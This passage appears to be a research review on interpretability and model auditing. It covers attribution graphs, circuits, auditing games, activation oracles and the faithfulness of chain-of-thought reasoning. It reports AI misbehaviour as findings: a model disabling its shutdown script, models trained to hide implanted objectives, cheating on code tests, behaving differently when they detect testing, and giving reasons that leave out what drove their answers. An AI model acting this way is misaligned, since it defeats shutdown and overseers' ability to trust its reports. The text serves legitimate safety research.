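A more basic failure is that a graph can leave out how the model chose its answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active just after the letter B, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Anthropic's research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a July 2025 method for adding explanations of attention to the graphs, so the estimate of a quarter may be out of date.

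In another case, someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This limitation is serious because developers most need an explanation when an unusual input causes a failure. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding nothing suspicious with their method would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

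### The rigged calculator

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In the case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, a user told it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also required it to report results accurately.

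From the outside, this could be a copying error or an attempt to deceive the user. The explanations from the team's NLA suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

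Because NLAs can produce false statements, the researchers built an attribution graph to check the NLA output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude was still processing the problem, before it had called the tool. When Claude wrote the answer, a feature for "ends in 92", which came from the tool's result, favoured 492, but the "ends in 91" features outweighed it.

Both the problem and the tool's result were therefore cues, and the problem had more influence on the answer. A developer could have discovered part of this without looking inside the model, by having the tool return different numbers and checking whether the answer changed. That test would not have shown that Claude had the answer before it called the tool. The edges in a graph are estimates, and a stronger test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether Claude then reports 492. The graph also explains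 only why Claude chose the number it did. Claude may have failed to mention the conflict for a separate reason, perhaps the instruction about hidden outputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so they did not have to train a stand-in or deal with the error terms that come with one. They used a test of subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", or "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" instead of "do".

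About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 the result was nearly perfect. "Enough" has a specific meaning here. The researchers replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average, then measured the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. If m is this difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

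where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from the model with every neuron set to its average. For example, if the difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with no neurons working normally and 4.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after ablating the circuit and leaving everything else alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

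The 100 neurons don't produce grammar by themselves, because the attention layers keep working and the other neurons keep their average activations. The sentences also follow four simple templates, and the count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two neurons.

Neurons had looked much less promising in earlier studies, partly because those studies analysed the combined output of each layer's neurons instead of the individual activations. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those combined outputs. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

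Still, a circuit for a whole task may not describe any one response well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for individual examples in five models. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, were similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task, but the neurons in them changed from one example to the next.

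### When several circuits fit

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true.

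The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They ran each one as if it were a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for every consistent way to interpret the neurons in these 85 circuits as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the steps of each. They tested each match with a form of patching. If an activation represents "at least one input is true", replacing it with the activation from another input should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

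The median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical rules at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Two circuits with no neurons in common can each produce the same answer. Suppose six neurons contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 to the score for an answer, and the model gives that answer if the score is at least 5. A circuit made of one 3 and one 2 is enough, and so is a circuit made of the other 3 and the other 2. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a more general version of this for language models, where the number of possible combinations is enormous.

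The same problem appears in larger networks, which matters because tiny ones may reveal little about language models. Méloux and colleagues, who accept that their tiny networks are toys, also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Varying the inputs produced circuits with different parts, but the circuits were interchangeable. Someone who saw only the different parts might wrongly conclude that the model handles each kind of input in its own way. However, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

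A stricter test, completeness, can rule out some alternative circuits. In the example with six neurons, ablating the first 3 and 2 leaves a score of 7, so the answer doesn't change and the circuit fails. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons passed almost perfectly, which is evidence against a separate backup circuit, though not against alternatives that share some of the same neurons.

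Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which cues matter, because all 85 circuits for exclusive-or respond to the inputs in the same way and differ only in how they compute the response. The reply is less reassuring for a large model, because researchers can compare circuits only on the inputs they try, and two circuits that match on those inputs may imply different behaviour on others.

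### Full reverse engineering and the pragmatic approach

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

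The team had been disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Methods such as SAEs still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and causal experiments were hard to interpret because networks can compensate for ablated parts. But partial understanding had proved useful. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers steered it away from that recognition, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. Their most effective steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

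The DeepMind team didn't always need to look inside the model to find the cause of its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defended full reverse engineering a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with wrong assumptions for a long time. Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works. Researchers can measure progress towards full reverse engineering, for example by checking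 whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, but every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, explaining one simple language task took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that it trained to have few connections. Gao believes the technique will extend to existing models, though this is still a guess.

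One commenter on Gao's essay objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, so demanding a practical goal may exclude the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop. It sees that work as one bet among several and wants to judge it by results on practical tasks.

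The pragmatic approach is the more sensible starting point for a developer who suspects a particular cue, since changing the prompt or running one steering experiment may confirm or rule it out. Showing that a model relies on no other cues is much harder and would require something close to the complete account that Gao wants. Nobody has produced such an account for a widely used model.

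## Blind audits and prediction tests

Developers have no complete account of any widely used model, so they rely on partial tools and need to know how much those tools help. This is hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers have therefore trained models to have a secret behaviour and asked investigators to find it. They have also asked investigators to predict the result of an experiment on an ordinary model, and checked the predictions by running it.

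### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave in an unusual way, called the implanted behaviour, and another team tries to discover it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, the game can measure a tool's uplift, which is how much better investigators do with the tool than without it. If they find the behaviour in 30 of 100 games by chatting with the model, and in 45 of 100 when they also have the tool, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

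Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the first large game of this kind, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their answers. The team trained Claude on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Dozens of seemingly unrelated habits therefore served a single goal, getting high scores from the reward model.

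*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. It contrasts this with a later game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access (inputs and outputs only) was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Four teams are a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can repeat it any number of times. Their agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the invented paper. The first SAE may have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating training data.

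Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested whether an NLA could reveal the motive without that help. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just list the habits. With no access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA explanations that described it as a known reward model bias.

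This is a real improvement, but the agents still lost at least 85% of the games. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some information about the invented paper. An auditor could copy a production model in the same way, but it is hard to tell how much of an explanation came from the activation and how much from what the copy had already learned.

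Training data could be more useful than the NLA. Agents that could search the early training data often found the invented paper in it almost immediately, and adding an NLA didn't help them. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched that data. An NLA helped those agents connect the model's odd habits to the motive, though it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

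### Activation oracles

An NLA describes an activation without being asked anything in particular. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a specific question about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), the question comes with placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

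h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Scaling v to the length of h makes the addition as large as the activation already there. The oracle can then accept activations of any size, including the difference between two models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activation. They then tested the oracles on models with implanted secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, it identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

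Oracles often give vague or false answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone reading the text could. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced vagueness and false answers with better training questions, activations from several layers and other changes. The oracles' score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. One oracle was right 46.6% of the time on the secret-word test. When Bauer and colleagues accepted only answers that appeared in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

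### AuditBench

A tool that finds one secret word may fail on a different kind of secret, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, where the cue is the user's employer.

All the models started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. The models' answers to questions about the behaviour often revealed it, so the researchers also trained them to hide it. One method used only examples of answers that hid the behaviour well, and the other added answers that revealed it as examples of what to avoid. Using every combination of these methods for each of the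 fourteen behaviours produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, one with only ordinary chat and 12 with an added tool, and ran each 16 times on every model.

With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the most successful tool, it found the behaviour in 58.0%. This tool used a second language model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. Similar tools that made the target write the user's next message, or forced it to begin its answer in a certain way, reached 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. When the agent had to write the inputs for these tools itself, it did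 no better than with chat alone.

White-box tools, which use the model's activations, helped with some kinds of training and not with others:

| Behaviour implanted with | Training against confession | Average white-box tool | Plain-text tool with prepared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
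| Conversations | Good examples only | About the same as chat | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

The scores in the first two rows are probably high because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write something similar when it continues a plain text. This is a good way to catch such a model, but the training data doesn't include a written description of an ordinary shortcut. The last row may be a better guide to how hard auditing can be, although nobody knows which row most resembles a model that picked up a behaviour by accident.

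### Why good evidence often didn't help

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found three common reasons.

The agent often made little use of the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could choose the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

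Other tools distracted or misled the agent. One gave it summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and similar dangers. Agents with these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They succeeded in 30.9% of runs, a lower rate than agents with no tool. Agents did even worse when the model was steered towards honesty, succeeding in 22.3% of runs, because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have.

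The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The SAE's clues were easier to follow for a model that had learned to criticise AI regulation. Features for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE and 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

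These failures are partly due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that how they set up a tool for the agent mattered as much as what the tool could do, though they say this may become less true as agents grow more capable. But a better agent can't fix a tool that produces misleading evidence.

### Traces of narrow finetuning

The main objection to auditing games is that implanting a behaviour may leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. Most implanted behaviours come from narrow finetuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed how obvious these traces can be.

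Researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after finetuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They averaged this difference at each of the first five words or word pieces. In one case, the average reflected the finetuning even though the texts had nothing to do with it. After the researchers added it to the activations of a model finetuned on false facts about baking, the model began writing about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

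An agent based on GPT-5 could use these traces to identify the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without them succeeded for 39%, even though it could send the models 50 prompts instead of five. The agent with traces got most of the details right for 30% of models, compared with 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Removing this constant signal made three models worse at predicting the finetuning data, as expected from overfitting, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Finetuning on a broad mixture of chats left few or no traces. Auditing tools could therefore do well on implanted behaviours by detecting a theme that is always active, but a shortcut learned during ordinary training may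 not have such a theme.

It is unclear whether mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data is a reliable remedy. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, though some models also learned the implanted facts less well. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing had no reliable effect. ("Model organism" is a common name for a model with an implanted behaviour.) In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four.

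Earlier comparisons had mostly ignored the fact that a behaviour is easier to discover when a model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the training until models with the same implanted behaviour showed it about equally often. They built 61 models this way, with behaviours such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. Activation oracles still did much better on some models than on others.

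The researchers then used these models to train 96 more. Each new model learned from the answers of a model from a different family, without seeing the original finetuning data. On average, oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in the new models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. They identified it 10.8% of the time when the researchers worked it into the data for one of a model's original training stages, which is closer to how a model might acquire an unintended habit.

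All these models were small, at about a billion weights, and the behaviours were harmless. Larger models might store behaviours differently. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any uplift measured on models trained in only one way. They also suggest that games with narrowly finetuned models overstate how well the tools would find an accidental cue.

### Finetuning a few parameters

Most auditing tools look for a behaviour in a model's output or activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how easily a model learns the behaviour. A model that already shows it in some situation the auditor hasn't found may need only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without the behaviour has more to learn.

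To limit how much a model can change, they finetune only a random fraction p of its adjustable weights on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. They then score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts, and compare this score, e(p), with the score after finetuning all the adjustable weights:

R = e(p) / e(1)

If finetuning 5% of the weights gives a score of 48 and finetuning all of them gives 80, R is 0.6. R doesn't distinguish between models if the fraction of weights finetuned is so small that no model learns anything, or so large that every model learns the behaviour.

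Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. One model, when told this, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour, none of which used that cue, couldn't distinguish these models from controls that never misbehaved. Limited finetuning could, usually most clearly when it changed 3% to 10% of the weights. It also distinguished seven models made with the AuditBench method from the original model, using examples related to the implanted behaviour but not identical to it. The researchers chose those seven because they showed their behaviours clearly, so limited finetuning may work less well on others.

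More importantly, they tried it on behaviours that nobody had implanted. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it couldn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights finetuned, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but safety training could also explain part of the difference. It presumably discourages recommending drugs more strongly than exaggerating what the model did, which could make drug recommendations harder to learn whether or not the model had a hidden tendency. Comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids this problem. Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes sounds distressed in long conversations, relearned that habit with fewer finetuned weights than two models without the habit needed to learn it.

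The method has the great advantage that the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour. But it doesn't reveal the trigger, so an auditor can find evidence suggesting that a model sometimes ignores dangers without learning which cue is responsible. The auditor also needs examples of the behaviour, and so has to suspect it already. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and they did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

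### CHIVE

To avoid the problems with implanted behaviours, researchers can study what ordinary models do anyway. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds surprising behaviour and looks for its cause by editing prompts. It has four steps:

1. Sampling: the model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
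2. Screening: another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. Editing: an agent changes the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each change, the model answers another 30 times, and the agent compares how often the behaviour occurs.
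4. Verification: a language model checks whether the edits changed what they were supposed to change and whether the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b, leaving the arithmetic unchanged, it appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma's answers therefore depended on the names when they should have followed from the arithmetic.

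Few people would have thought to test for this before seeing the mistake. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so developers can afford thousands. CHIVE still depends on the screening model flagging odd behaviour, and it skips behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers to a prompt, so it could miss a cue that causes a serious error once in a hundred answers.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the agent's written explanations as possibly incomplete or wrong, and use only the measured effects of edits as right answers.

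### Do the tools help predict what matters?

Karvonen and colleagues used these measured effects to build a new test of interpretability tools. They gave a language model, the predictor, an original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. For example, the claim about renaming max and min was true because that edit changed the rate by 83 points.

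Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. The table gives each predictor's AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
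| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's performance, and two clearly worsened it. The tools also didn't help with claims about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more consultations made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The researchers had little reason to want this result, since several of them had helped develop activation oracles or NLAs.

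The predictors did pay attention to the tools. With an NLA, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a reasonable-sounding explanation misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from using the name. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had traced the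 name to the default setting and leaned towards the right answer.

The tools usually described both the cue and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, a language model checked every NLA explanation that the predictor had read. Three of the claims (0.6%) had an explanation stating that the cue caused the behaviour. Checking the explanations for every position in the conversation raised this only to 1.2%. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

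This helps explain why the same tools did well in auditing games. In a model with a secret word, the word is active even though it isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The names max and min, by contrast, are in the prompt, so finding them in the activations confirms that Gemma encodes them but doesn't show whether they caused the mistake.

### How far the negative result extends

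Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. They excluded steering and patching because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against those methods, or against circuit tracing, which the researchers did not test. Activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, or the information may be there and current tools fail to extract it.

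Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, and if 0.82 were close to the limit, even an excellent tool could raise the score only slightly. That could explain the lack of improvement, but not why the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions so much worse.

A more serious limitation is that every behaviour in the test had a cause that a clean edit could reveal. Developers don't need an interpretability tool for such behaviours, because running the edit gives a better answer. They most want these tools for questions that edits can't easily settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. This seems a good reason for caution. But a silent suspicion is harder to detect from the conversation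 than a misleading parameter name, so a tool could add more, though its answers would also be much harder to check.

Supporters of NLAs could reply that their main use is to suggest explanations, which other methods should then test. Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether NLAs are needed for this. They took four cases where an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the calculator that returned 492, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published explanation at least 60% of the time. An NLA may therefore be less necessary for suggesting explanations than those cases imply. But the researchers wrote the descriptions after they knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess, and four cases are too few to estimate how often a developer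 would have thought of the right explanation unaided.

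## What models say about their own reasons

The easiest way to get a possible explanation of a model's answer is to ask the model for one. The explanation may be false, as when Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This seems more promising because the model can use that text to work out the answer, though a cue can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it.

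### The hint experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Give the model multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions with a hint that points to one option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the questions where the hint changed the answer to the option it pointed to.
4. Count how often the reasoning for those questions credits the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning credits it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Karvonen and colleagues therefore asked each question 10 times with the hint and 10 times without it. They treated the hint as the cause only if the hinted answer was at least 50 percentage points more common with it.

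Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, the prompts included worked examples in which the first option was always correct. Models then tended to choose the first option, and they did not mention the pattern in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had driven their answers. For some kinds of hint, the rate of mention was as low as 25%.

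Such rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic classifiers to score reasoning models, and one classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful while the other classified 82.6%. Their results differed most, by 43 points, for hints in which the user suggests an answer, perhaps because repeating a user's opinion is hard to distinguish from relying on it. The higher rates are therefore weak evidence that models have improved since Anthropic's study. Using a rough keyword search, *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their chain of thought than in their final answers, so a developer who can read the reasoning has an advantage over a user who sees only the answer.

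Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards can work very badly. Karvonen and colleagues took answers that a hint had caused and asked the model why it had given them. Qwen3-8B, running with no chain of thought, credited the hint for 9% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. The figures for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were 38% and 0%.

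Attributing every verdict to the hint would be no more informative. When Claude Opus 4.8 used the transcripts to explain the same verdicts on personal disputes, it always attributed them to the user's opinion, even when the model would have given the same verdict without it.

The test also becomes less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that it works only on models that fall for hints, which newer models do less often. Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer that Karvonen and colleagues had to include hints pointing to the correct option. These hint tests also used models older than the leading ones of late 2026. Even if a newer model ignores every planted hint, its reasoning may still leave out other cues that influence its answer.

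### Unfaithful reasoning without hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such omissions without planting anything. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?"

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when the researchers asked whether it is, Gemini answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its stated reason was that "south of" can't be meaningfully applied to places on different continents.

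Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention hints in Anthropic's study, so a very low rate on one test of faithfulness is weak evidence of how a model will do on others.

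A more innocent explanation for some of these contradictions is that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which may then lead it to a different answer. However, Arcuschin and colleagues found that activations already partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. That doesn't prove that the model used this leaning, and the researchers say they have not established the direction of cause and effect.

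Editing a prompt can give clearer evidence. CHIVE, the system that investigates odd behaviour by editing prompts, found one example when Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 runs. Popularity may have contributed, but the show's position in the list mattered more, and the model's reasoning didn't mention it.

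### Biases that models act on but don't mention

Omissions like this matter more when a model makes decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on job applications, loan applications and university admissions. A language model read 30 inputs from each task and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, a language model then wrote two versions of every application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing or reversing it.

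The researchers reported an attribute as an unmentioned bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. They used "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

In one test of 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

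| Model | Decision | Attribute favoured | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Minority religion | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Formal writing | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Job interview | Name associated with Black people | 3.4 points |
| QwQ-32B | Job interview | Ability to speak Spanish | 4.0 points |
| QwQ-32B | University admission | Female applicant | 6.0 points |

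All the unmentioned gender biases favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. The direction of an effect is less certain than its existence, because an edit can change more than one thing. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested attributes for this reason, and some flawed edits probably remained. To check the method, they instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply 40 biases without mentioning them, and the method found 34.

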